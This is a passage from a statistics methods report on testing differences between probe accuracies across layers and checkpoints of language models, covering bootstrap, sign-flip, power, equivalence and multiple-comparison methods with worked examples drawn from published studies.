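Pairing halves the standard error of the difference in this example. The paired standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 0.69 points, and the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 2.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate test sets would give a standard error of 1.38 points and a p-value of 0.38.

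When used to compare probes, McNemar's test treats the test items as independent, although errors within a sentence are related. It also does not account for variation from retraining the probes, and in ELMo the better layer changed with the probe seed. Layer 1's lead of about 96 tokens with seed 1 is significant if the probes disagree on at most about 2,400 tokens, which requires them to share only about a fifth of their errors. Layer 2's lead of about 57 tokens with seed 0 would be significant only if the probes shared nearly three quarters of their errors. A researcher could therefore find a significant advantage for layer 1 with one seed and no significant difference, or even a significant advantage for layer 2, with another.

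The paired bootstrap can deal with both problems:

1. For each test sentence, count how many more tokens probe A tags correctly than probe B. If there are several probe seeds for each layer, average the counts over them.
2. Draw sentences at random with replacement until the sample has as many sentences as the test set.
3. Divide the total difference in the sample by its total number of tokens.
4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

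Resampling whole sentences keeps related errors together. To include the uncertainty from the probe seed, the researcher also draws the probe runs with replacement in each repetition. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use. He calculates that about 15,000 give a 95% chance of estimating a one-sided p-value of 2.5% to within a tenth of its value. This bootstrap does not include variation from the choice of training examples, which requires repeated splits and the corrected variance for them.

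### Resampling checkpoints and examples together

The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues released with the MultiBERTs, extends the bootstrap to claims about a procedure. To compare two layers across m checkpoints, a researcher trains probes on both layers of every checkpoint, scores them all on the same n test examples and records every right and wrong answer. The analysis then has five steps:

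1. For each checkpoint, layer and example, average the results over the probe seeds.
2. Draw m checkpoints with replacement from the m available.
3. Draw n test examples with replacement.
4. Compute the difference between the layers' accuracies, averaged over the drawn checkpoints and examples. Use the same draw for both layers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.

Step 1 averages the inner runs (here, the probe seeds within a checkpoint) without resampling them. Step 2 still captures their noise, because it resamples the checkpoint averages, and the noise contributes to the differences between those averages.

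The p-value is one-sided. In a test of whether the first layer is better, the null hypothesis is that its true advantage is zero or negative, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the computed advantage is negative. A researcher who didn't predict in advance which layer would be better should compute the shares of negative and positive advantages and double the smaller one.

Sellam and colleagues describe three designs, which differ in how the checkpoints enter:

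- In the fixed-baseline design, one side of the comparison is a single number, such as human accuracy or the score of one released model. The researcher resamples only the other side's checkpoints.
- In the paired design, both conditions use the same checkpoints. Comparisons between two layers belong here, and so do comparisons of a network before and after some further training. The shared draw lets the method account for the correlation between the two scores.
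- In the unpaired design, the two conditions have separate checkpoints, as when two architectures are compared. The researcher draws the checkpoints separately for each condition but uses the same test examples. This treats the seed errors of the two conditions as independent, and it overstates the uncertainty if they are positively correlated.

A theorem shows that the bootstrap distribution approaches the true distribution of the error as the numbers of checkpoints and test examples grow in a fixed proportion. It assumes that the scores have finite variance and that the metric is an average over independent test examples, as accuracy is. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for measures such as AUROC, which are not simple averages. Their example relies on this conjecture because their bias correlation is not an average either. The theorem also doesn't establish how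 many checkpoints are enough.

They applied the method to an attempt to reduce the gender bias described in the previous section. The intervention, counterfactual data augmentation, swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. They continued training each of the 25 MultiBERTs on such text for 50,000 steps, which makes a paired comparison with the original checkpoints. The bias correlation fell by 0.162, with p = 0.001. They also trained 25 new networks on the altered text from the start and compared these with the 25 that had received only the extra steps. This comparison is unpaired. The correlation was 0.192 for the new networks and 0.256 for the others, and the p-value depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

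| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds and occupations | 0.132 |
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear benefit from training on the altered text from the start, but that p-value applies only to these 60 occupations, and others might give a different result. Resampling only the occupations leaves out the variation between networks. If the bootstrap distributions are roughly normal, the three p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.04. The two partial errors combine to 0.05 (the square root of 0.03² + 0.04²), which is close to the full error of 0.06. The difference may come from rounding, interactions between checkpoints and occupations, or the use of only 1,000 repetitions, since a p-value of 0.005 then depends on just five of them.

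### Comparisons with only a few checkpoints

Most researchers have far fewer than 25 checkpoints. Suppose layer 1's advantage over layer 2 in five checkpoints is +0.4, +0.1, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4 points. The mean is 0.2 points, the standard deviation is 0.255 and the standard error is 0.255/√5 = 0.114.

With five values, a t-interval multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96 to account for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. The 95% interval is 0.2 ± 0.32 points, or about −0.12 to 0.52, and the p-value is 0.15. This calculation assumes that the differences are normally distributed. With three checkpoints, the multiplier rises to 4.30. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports t-intervals for its three training seeds. It analyzes positive ratios between models on a logarithmic scale, which would also suit a comparison of description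 lengths.

The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero if neither layer is better, which is a weaker assumption than normality. A difference of +0.4 was then as likely as −0.4, and the five signs could have come out in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways. The test computes the mean for each and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed mean of 0.2, which is equivalent to a total of 1.0. Only three combinations reach a total of 1.0 or more: all signs positive, only the 0.1 negative, and only the 0.2 negative. Their mirror images reach −1.0 or less, so p = 6/32 = 0.19.

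Even if all five differences had been positive and large, the p-value would have been 2/32 = 0.0625. The smallest two-sided p-value from n checkpoints is 2/2ⁿ, so a sign-flip test with five checkpoints cannot reach 0.05. With six, it can reach 0.03, but only if all six differences have the same sign. A researcher who commits to a direction before seeing the data can use a one-sided test, whose smallest p-value with five checkpoints is 1/32, or 0.03.

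The symmetry assumption can also fail. If layer 1 is slightly better in most networks but much worse in the occasional failed run, the differences are skewed, and the test can give misleading results about the mean. The two outliers among the ten Pythia runs at 410M parameters suggest that this can happen in practice.

A bootstrap over the same five checkpoints gives a more optimistic result. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five checkpoints with replacement, few enough to list. The middle 95% of the resulting means runs from −0.02 to 0.38 points, an interval about 63% as wide as the t-interval. The mean is negative in 101 of the 3,125 samples, so the one-sided bootstrap p-value is 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the t-test and 0.09 for the sign-flip test. A researcher who used the bootstrap could therefore report a significant difference when neither of the other tests gives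 a significant result.

Hesterberg explains why the bootstrap interval is too narrow. The bootstrap standard error of a mean divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which makes the standard error 0.894 times as large as it should be when n is 5. The percentile interval also behaves as if it used a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 2.78 needed, which multiplies its width by a further 0.706. More bootstrap repetitions don't help, because they only reduce the simulation's random error. The table gives the combined effect for normally distributed data, with the smallest sign-flip p-value for comparison.

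| Checkpoints | Bootstrap interval's width compared with the t-interval | Chance of missing the true value on each side (should be 2.5%) | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 7.7% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 82% | 4.8% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 91% | 3.6% | 0.000002 |
| 40 | 96% | 3.0% | below 10⁻¹¹ |

With five checkpoints, a bootstrap interval labelled 95% contains the true value only about 85% of the time. The Multi-Bootstrap has the same weakness when it resamples checkpoints, so it works much better with the 25 MultiBERTs than with five checkpoints.

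The t-test and the sign-flip test over checkpoints have a different limitation. Every checkpoint uses the same test examples, so these tests leave out the variance from test sampling, as in the "seeds only" row of the bias comparison. A rough remedy is to add that variance. If a paired bootstrap over sentences gives the mean difference a standard error of 0.08 points, the combined standard error is √(0.114² + 0.08²) = 0.14 points. With the multiplier kept at 2.78, which is somewhat cautious, the interval widens to about −0.19 to 0.59.

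### Pseudo-replication

Ten probes on each of five checkpoints give 50 scores but only five independent networks, so counting the scores as 50 networks is pseudo-replication. This can greatly increase the false positive rate. In the invented example from the beginning of the report, the standard deviation is 0.4 points between checkpoints and 0.1 points between probe seeds. Suppose a researcher trains ten probes on each of two checkpoints from the same recipe and runs an ordinary t-test on the two sets of scores. Because the recipes are identical, a significant result would be a false positive for any claim about recipes. The test finds significance whenever the averages differ by more than about 0.09 points, but they typically differ by about 0.4 to 0.6 points, so about 87% of these comparisons would be significant. With 100 probes on each checkpoint, the share rises to 96%, because averaging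 over more probes gives a more precise estimate of the difference between these two particular networks.

The simplest remedy is to average the probe runs within each checkpoint and analyze one number per checkpoint. A statistical model with a random effect for each pretraining run does much the same and can handle unequal numbers of probes. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses such a model, or standard errors clustered by run, for repeated measurements of the same training run.

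Overlapping text samples cause the same problem. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), treating 64 overlapping subsamples as independent pushed the p-values far below 0.05, so the paper reports effect sizes from a coarser analysis.

Studies that combine many tasks are harder to judge. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of ranking neurons by how much they reveal about a grammatical property. They trained probes on the top-ranked neurons and compared accuracies with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. Their 156 pairs came from combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer (2, 7 or 12) in one multilingual BERT checkpoint. With the top 10 neurons,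 a probe that assumes normally distributed activations was significantly more accurate than a linear probe for six of the seven rankings they tried.

The 156 pairs are not fully independent because each combination of language and attribute appears at three layers, so 52 might be a fairer count. The test supports the conclusion that one probe beats the other across many languages and attributes in this network, but it doesn't show that the advantage would hold if the network were retrained. Antverg and Belinkov got mostly similar results on a second multilingual model, XLM-R, which is better evidence that the finding generalizes than a smaller p-value from the first model would have been.

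Pairing runs carefully doesn't remove the limit either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied how two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 7B language model respond to further training with random rewards. In each of 16 paired runs, both checkpoints learned from the same responses and rewards, so differences in the responses or rewards couldn't explain a difference between the checkpoints. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. But both checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so the 16 pairs measure only variation in the further training.

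*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers the objection that requiring other model seeds is impractical because most models have none. It replies that this difficulty doesn't make generalizability less important, and that not every study has to examine every kind of generalizability.

### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) argues that many comparisons in natural language processing have too little power.

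Card and colleagues give an example with 500 test items, in which a new model's true accuracy is 2 points higher than the old one's. The models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the items, the new model alone is right on 6%, and the old model alone is right on 4%. Simulating many such test sets and running McNemar's test on each gives a power of about 25%, so about three in four studies would miss the improvement.

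The studies that do detect the true difference would overestimate it. With so few items, only an unusually large observed difference is significant, and the significant differences in the simulation average 1.9 times the true one, or about 4 points. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the significant differences average only 1.1 times the true one. Low power also makes a significant difference more likely to point in the wrong direction. If researchers mainly publish significant gaps between layers, the published gaps from small test sets will be too large on average.

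The smallest difference that a McNemar test detects with 80% power is approximately

$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

where q is the share of test items on which exactly one probe is right. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Test items | q = 2% | q = 5% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 points | 1.98 points | 2.80 points |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
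| 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the worked example with 1,000 items, q is 4.8% and the smallest detectable difference is 1.9 points, so reliably detecting a true gap of 1.2 points would have required about 2,600 items. In the ELMo study, if the probes on layers 1 and 2 disagree on 3% of the tokens, the smallest detectable difference is 0.20 points and the test set of 56,684 tokens is barely large enough to detect the gap in question. Correlated errors within sentences reduce its power further.

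Reducing disagreement to a quarter has the same effect as using four times as many test items. Probes on neighboring layers probably agree on most tokens, so comparing them should be more sensitive than comparing probes on two unrelated models. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which derives the formula above, makes a similar point about video question answering. With the same number of items, a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that rarely disagreed was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points between two that often did. It also concludes that finding no significant difference on 200 items establishes very little when two systems often disagree.

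A researcher can estimate q before the main study from the probes' predictions on validation data. Card and colleagues checked this on submissions to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on the validation and test data. The assumed difference is harder to choose. It should be the smallest gap that would matter for the conclusion, or a range of plausible gaps. Card and colleagues advise against using the observed difference to calculate power after the study, because the result only restates the p-value.

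Card and colleagues also estimated power for published comparisons on GLUE, a set of language tasks. On one task with 1,725 test items, the smallest detectable improvement over the best system was 1.62 points, but papers claiming a new record reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. Using typical improvements and agreement rates, Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of the reported improvements they examined. These figures rely on regressions because most of the papers did not report a significance test.

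For a claim about a procedure, the number of checkpoints usually limits statistical power. Suppose a layer's true advantage is 0.2 points and its standard deviation across checkpoints is 0.25, about the same as in the example with five checkpoints. A t-test would have power of a little over 25% with five checkpoints, about 60% with ten and about 80% with 15. The 25 MultiBERTs would be enough, but a test on one of the ten-run Pythia collections would miss the difference about 40% of the time.

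When a study resamples both checkpoints and examples, no simple formula gives the power of the whole analysis, and simulation is more reliable. The researcher generates artificial scores with an assumed difference and assumed variances, runs the planned test on them and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) did this for an experiment with AI agents in markets, using the same estimator as in its main analysis. For some comparisons, no effect in the simulated range reached 80% power, so a null result there gives almost no information about whether the treatment worked.

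### Showing that two layers are equivalent

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two layers are equally good. In the example with 1,000 items, the difference was not significant, but the 95% interval reached 2.6 points. The data are compatible with no difference and also with a difference more than ten times as large as the ELMo gap. A very large test set can make even a 0.05-point difference significant, though it is too small to matter.

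An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the difference is small. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The researcher rejects this hypothesis if two one-sided tests are both significant at the 5% level, one testing whether the difference is above the negative margin and the other whether it is below the positive margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% in its own tail.

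For the five checkpoints, the 90% interval is 0.2 ± 2.13 × 0.114, or about −0.04 to 0.44 points. The layers are equivalent on this test set with a margin of 0.5 points, but with a margin of 0.3 the study can show neither equivalence nor a difference. For the two probes with 1,000 test items, the 90% interval is 0.06 to 2.34 points, so even a margin of 2 points would be too small to show equivalence.

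The result depends heavily on the margin, so the researcher has to choose it before seeing the scores, and the purpose of the comparison is the best guide. In ELMo, moving from a representation without context to one with context raised probe accuracy by 3.8 points, so someone studying the effect of context might treat differences below 0.5 points as negligible. Someone who wants to claim that part of speech peaks at layer 1 can't use that margin, because the gap between layers 1 and 2 is smaller than 0.5 points.

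A study can only show equivalence if its confidence interval is narrower than the range between the margins, so small studies rarely succeed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which measured whether narratives changed the approval rate in a decision task, used a margin of 3 points. With 20 trials per condition, the smallest detectable effect was about 44 points, far above the margin. Pooling all 14,618 trials reduced it to about 2 points, and the observed effect was 0.3 points. Pooling gives this much precision only if the trials are independent.

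## Testing a whole curve of layers and naming the best layer

A researcher who plans to compare two particular layers needs one test, but a reader of a layer profile can compare any two points on the curve. BERT-Base has 12 layers plus an embedding layer, which makes 13 levels and 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 possible pairwise tests. A 24-layer model with its embeddings has 300.

If no layer truly differs from any other, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold, so the 78 tests produce about four false positives on average and the 300 tests produce 15. These averages hold however strongly the tests depend on one another, but the false positives tend to come in groups, because a single layer that scores low by chance can differ "significantly" from most of the other 12. If the noise is independent and equally large at the 13 levels, the chance of at least one false positive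 among the 78 tests is about 76%.

### Two corrections for a list of p-values

Holm's 1979 procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. With m tests and a 5% level, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that test and all later ones as not significant. The procedure controls the error rate under any dependence between the tests.

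Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values in the same way, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m and finds the largest k whose p-value meets its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are declared significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

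The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a specific kind of positive dependence, and the 78 differences between layers may not meet this condition. A stricter version is valid under any dependence. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 4.9 for 78 tests.

Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, report p-values that show the difference. They compared small networks with two, three and four hidden layers, trained to predict how well variants of a protein work. Some networks were plain, and others first turned each amino acid into a learned vector, called a token, either independently or with added information about pairs of positions ("interaction tokens"). The researchers ran 11 tests on prediction accuracy, and the table gives the six smallest p-values.

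| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain network, 4 layers against 2 | 0.00006 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | Plain network, 3 against 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 | 0.0091 |
| 3 | Independent tokens, 4 against 2 | 0.002 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| 4 | Interaction tokens, 3 against 2 | 0.010 | 0.0063 | 0.0182 |
| 5 | Independent tokens, 3 against 2 | 0.015 | 0.0071 | 0.0227 |
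| 6 | Interaction tokens, 4 against 2 | 0.171 | 0.0083 | 0.0273 |

Holm's procedure stops at the fourth test, so three results are significant. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, five would be significant. Five would also be significant without any correction, because the other six p-values are all above 0.17.

Holm's procedure suits a paper that will present each significant difference as a finding. If the paper only aims to show broadly where differences lie, a few errors do little harm, and controlling the false discovery rate is more suitable.

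Either correction covers only the tests it is applied to. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares how well the layers of two language models predict activity in 416 brain regions. For each pair of layers, it runs a sign-flip test in every region, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across that pair's tests. If two layers predict equally well in every region, there is still up to a 5% chance that at least one region comes out "significant". Among 78 such pairs, about four could have a false positive.

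### How many seeds a corrected test needs

With 78 tests, Holm's procedure finds no significant differences unless the smallest p-value is below 0.05/78, or 0.00064. A sign-flip test on n checkpoints cannot give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, so it needs at least 12 checkpoints, and with 12, the same layer must have the higher accuracy on all of them.

A t-test has no such floor, but its power falls. The table uses the earlier example, in which one layer's true advantage is 0.2 points and its standard deviation across checkpoints is 0.25.

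| Tests in the family | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Fewest checkpoints for a sign-flip test | Checkpoints for 80% power with a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | about 15 |
| 21 (6 layers and embeddings) | 0.0024 | 10 | about 28 |
| 78 (12 layers and embeddings) | 0.00064 | 12 | about 34 |
| 300 (24 layers and embeddings) | 0.00017 | 14 | about 40 |

The 25 MultiBERTs would be enough to test one pair of layers chosen in advance, but not to pick that pair out of all 78. Ten Pythia runs allow a sign-flip test with at most 25 comparisons, which covers all 21 pairs in the six-layer 14M model but not all the pairs in a model with more layers.

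The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict when many layers differ. If at least four of the 78 pairs of layers show a difference with the same sign in all ten runs, each has a p-value of 0.00195. This is below 0.0026, the threshold for the fourth smallest p-value, so all of them are significant.

### A test on the largest difference

Holm's procedure pays for its generality. It has to allow for the worst possible dependence between the tests, but neighboring layers score alike, so the 78 differences contain much less than 78 separate pieces of information. A permutation test on the largest difference estimates how much the dependence matters from the data:

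1. For each checkpoint, average the accuracy over probe seeds and compute the 78 differences between layers.
2. Average each difference over the checkpoints and record the largest average, ignoring its sign.
3. For each checkpoint, flip a coin. On tails, reverse the signs of all 78 of its differences together. Then compute the largest average again.
4. Repeat step 3 for every combination of signs, or for 10,000 random ones if there are too many.
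5. Take the 95th percentile of these largest values as the threshold. Every pair whose observed difference exceeds it is significant.

The test controls the family-wise error rate, because if no layer is better, the largest difference passes the threshold in only about 5% of studies. It assumes that the differences are jointly symmetric around zero when no layer is better. Reversing the signs of all of a checkpoint's differences together preserves the correlations between layers. Shuffling the layer labels within each checkpoint would be simpler, but it would treat layers 1 and 12 as if they were as closely related as layers 1 and 2.

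As an extreme case, suppose the 13 levels form three groups, and the scores within each group rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next. The 78 differences between levels then reduce to three, one for each pair of groups. With many checkpoints, the threshold on the largest difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, while Holm's procedure would require 3.4 for its first rejection. If the noise at all 13 levels were independent, the threshold would be about 3.3, only slightly below Holm's.

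The larger benefit is that the test can need fewer checkpoints. A single permutation test covers the whole curve, so with n checkpoints the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ and the significance threshold doesn't have to be divided by 78. Six checkpoints can therefore be enough. Differences between distant layers usually vary more than differences between neighbors and may dominate the maximum. Dividing each average difference by its standard error prevents this, but standard errors estimated from six checkpoints are unreliable.

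For a claim about one checkpoint, the researcher can run the same test with sentences in place of checkpoints. Each version leaves out the variation that the other covers.

### The bias from choosing the best layer

Papers often report the score of the best layer. If the researcher chose that layer by its test score, the reported score is too high on average, because a layer can come first partly by luck on those test examples.

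Suppose L layers have the same true accuracy and each measured accuracy has standard error σ. If the errors are independent, the highest score overstates the true accuracy by c_L × σ on average, where c_L is 1.67 for L = 13 and 1.97 for L = 25. Layers share their test examples, so their errors have some correlation ρ, which reduces the bias to c_L × σ × √(1 − ρ). With L = 13, 97.4% accuracy and 1,000 test examples, the bias is 0.84 points if the errors are independent and 0.38 points if ρ is 0.8. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.27 and 0.12 points. The bias is close to zero when one layer is far ahead of the rest. It matters most when the layers have similar accuracy, which is also when the choice of layer is least certain. Lu and colleagues report the score of a selected best layer, and their control benchmark had only 48 items, so the bias could reach several points.

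Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained logistic-regression probes at every stage of six models, both pretrained and untrained, on three benchmarks, 36 combinations in all. Choosing the stage by test score instead of validation data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191.

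The choice of data also changed which stage performed better. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the intermediate stage that Jeon and colleagues chose on test data beat the output stage, but the one they chose on validation data trailed it by more than 0.01. In one model, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. In 11 combinations, the intermediate peak remained with validation data. The largest, at 0.202, also appeared in the untrained copy of the same network, so it came from the architecture, not from training.

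The 0.034 probably overstates the selection bias. Jeon and colleagues subtract the test score of the stage chosen on validation data from the highest test score, and the chosen stage is sometimes really worse. In one benchmark, the validation and test recordings come from different people, with only four people in the test set, so a poor choice is easy to make. One model's validation scores were also nearly tied across stages, so different stages were chosen in two of its runs, and its measured gain from pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

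Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a much smaller effect, between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. They probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, at 12 layers of each model. They divided 800 examples per task into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the scores on the other two. All the parts came from the same vocabulary, so a layer that scored well on two usually scored well on the third.

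Their layer selection partly depends on the test data, as Acharya and colleagues point out. They chose the layer for part 1 using probe scores on parts 2 and 3, but the probe scored on part 2 had trained on parts 1 and 3. A nested design avoids this by setting part 1 aside, splitting the rest into training and validation sets to choose the layer, and then scoring part 1 once with that layer.

The simplest fix is to choose the layer on validation data and report its score on separate test data. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of the chosen layer's performance, though another layer may be better. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by cross-validating on the training set. It picks the layer with the highest AUROC out of 32, taking the earliest if there is a tie, before scoring any evaluation set.

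The same rule applies to other settings. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects a signal into a model's activations and tests whether a probe can locate it. It chooses the probe's layer and the signal's strength on two seeds, scores them on the third and rotates through all three. But it acknowledges that its main analysis uses a fixed setting chosen after the sweep. In that analysis, accuracy was 83.1% for the probe and 37.7% for the model's own answers. That gap is far too large for selection to explain, but a gap of one or two points would need to be confirmed on new data.

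### An interval for the peak layer

Choosing the layer on validation data gives an honest score but does not show how certain the choice is. To find out, the researcher can repeat the whole selection in each bootstrap sample:

1. Draw sentences with replacement, and also checkpoints if the claim is about a procedure. Use the same draw for every layer.
2. Compute the accuracy of every layer on the draw, averaged over probe seeds.
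3. Record which layer scores highest.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often each layer wins.

The smallest set of layers that contains the most accurate layer 95% of the time is a first estimate of the plausible peaks. If the set is layers 5, 6 and 7, the peak is fairly well located, but if it includes layers 2 and 11, the profile is too flat to name a single best layer.

A layer's share of the wins is not the probability that it is truly best. If two layers are equally good, a small difference in the test sample decides which one wins more often, and each layer's share is equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. So in one study out of ten, one of the two layers gets more than 95% of the wins and the other drops out of the set.

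The test on the largest difference gives a safer set of plausible peaks. If its threshold is 0.3 points, the set contains every layer within 0.3 points of the highest score. For an invented profile of 96.8, 97.3, 97.5, 97.4 and 97.0, these are the second, third and fourth layers. The set leaves out the true best layer only if another layer scores more than 0.3 points higher, which happens in at most about 5% of studies.

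In most layer charts, each interval covers a single layer. With 13 layers and independent errors, at least one 95% interval would miss its layer's true accuracy in 49% of studies. A 95% simultaneous band contains the entire true curve in 95% of studies. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) makes this distinction for curves of accuracy against amount of computation, and labels its own intervals as pointwise, meaning that each covers a single point on the curve. It also solves its optimization problems again in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, which follows the same principle as selecting the best layer again in each sample.

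Intervals can also leave out sources of uncertainty. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes that detect attacks on AI agents. It computes its intervals by resampling whole sequences of agent steps and lists what they omit, including the training split, the probe's training and the choice of diagnostics.

*PRISM* (2026), which studies language models that call software tools, computes an interval at each layer by resampling groups of related scenarios. In one setting, 3,491 of the 10,000 samples contained only one class, so the score was undefined and the analysis dropped them. One would expect roughly this many dropped samples if a single group held every example of one class. In that case, the intervals computed from the remaining samples and the choice of layer both depend heavily on that group.

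*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a range of layers around each peak for five properties of a small model's answers. For one of them, whether the model answers obscure questions correctly, the range covers the whole network, and the paper states that this peak gives no information about depth.

### Are the layers of one network independent observations?

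In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked each reference's title, author list, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a document). In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they trained linear probes on 80% of the topics to predict whether each field was wrong, and tested them on the rest.

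The profiles differ by field. For author names, the AUROC falls to 0.892 at layer 8, rises to 0.935 at layer 46 and then declines. For years, it drops from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62. To test for trends, Chen and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between layer number and AUROC, which is 1 if AUROC always rises with depth and −1 if it always falls.

| Field | Correlation with depth | p-value | Peak layer | 95% interval for the peak |
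|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | +0.76 | 0.0000004 | 48 | 46 to 48 |
| Authors | +0.60 | 0.0003 | 46 | 44 to 46 |
| Title | +0.55 | 0.001 | 64 | 62 to 64 |
| Venue | +0.37 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 to 48 |
| Year | −0.52 | 0.003 | 2 | 2 to 2 |

The p-values match a test on 32 independent observations, which suggests that Chen and colleagues counted every second layer of the 64 as a separate data point. These layers are not independent, because each one passes most of its activations on to the next and the probes on all of them use the same training and test references. A lucky set of test references can raise accuracy at many consecutive layers at once.

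Smooth curves can easily show a trend by chance. If a curve moves up or down at random at each of 32 steps, it has no tendency to rise or fall, but a Spearman test would still give a significant trend at the 5% level in roughly three quarters of cases and a p-value below 0.001 in more than half of all cases. Real profiles may wander less than this, but the example shows that the p-values can't be relied on.

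The comparisons between fields have the same weakness. To test whether the five correlations differ by more than chance, Chen and colleagues shuffled the field labels across all the scores. The shuffling breaks up the smooth curves, so the shuffled correlations stay near zero and the real ones look extreme. Five smooth curves that drifted independently would, on average, have correlations that differ more than the observed ones.

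The correlations are still useful as descriptions of this network's profiles on these references, but they describe some profiles poorly. The profile for the authors field rises from a dip and then falls again. The years field has a correlation of −0.52, whereas a steady decline would give one near −1.

Chen and colleagues do not say what they resampled to get the intervals for the peak layer. They mention 10,000 resamples and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to break ties. They can't have resampled the layers, because a sample of 32 drawn with replacement from 32 layers omits any given layer 36% of the time. The peak for years would have moved whenever layer 2 was missing, so its interval could not have been 2 to 2.

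If the added noise was the only variation, the intervals show how the peak responds to changes of 0.001 in AUROC. Sampling error is probably much larger. The model named the authors correctly in about 14% of 12,000 references, so the ten test topics should contain about 330 correct cases, which Chen and colleagues matched with as many wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.93 on that many references has a standard error of about 0.01, even if references on the same topic are independent. Errors partly cancel when neighboring layers are compared, so the differences between them are more certain, but by an unknown amount.

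Chen and colleagues also say that the intervals for four of the five fields do not overlap. In their table, the intervals for authors and DOI both include layer 46, so at most three are separate from one another. The contrast between years, which peak at the start, and titles, which peak at the end, is more likely to hold. To check it, they could redraw the test topics, or preferably repeat the split by topic, and find the peak again each time. Their replication on a second model tested how well a probe trained on one field works on another, not the layer profiles, so the peak locations come from one checkpoint.

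### Fixing the tests in advance

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose more carefully which tests to run. They asked where a network represents interactions, meaning cases in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. They compared networks of different depths, meaning different numbers of hidden layers, rather than different layers of one network. For each network, they evaluated prediction accuracy, how well the predictions reproduced the measured interactions, and how well a linear probe could recover those interactions from the final hidden layer.

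They first planned 17 tests between architectures. Later, but before looking at any results from deeper networks, they planned 40 more, one for each combination of four architectures, two depth comparisons (three layers against two, and four against two) and five outcomes. They ran every network with the same 20 training seeds, so each test compares 20 pairs. They used an exact sign-flip test over all 1,048,576 combinations of signs.

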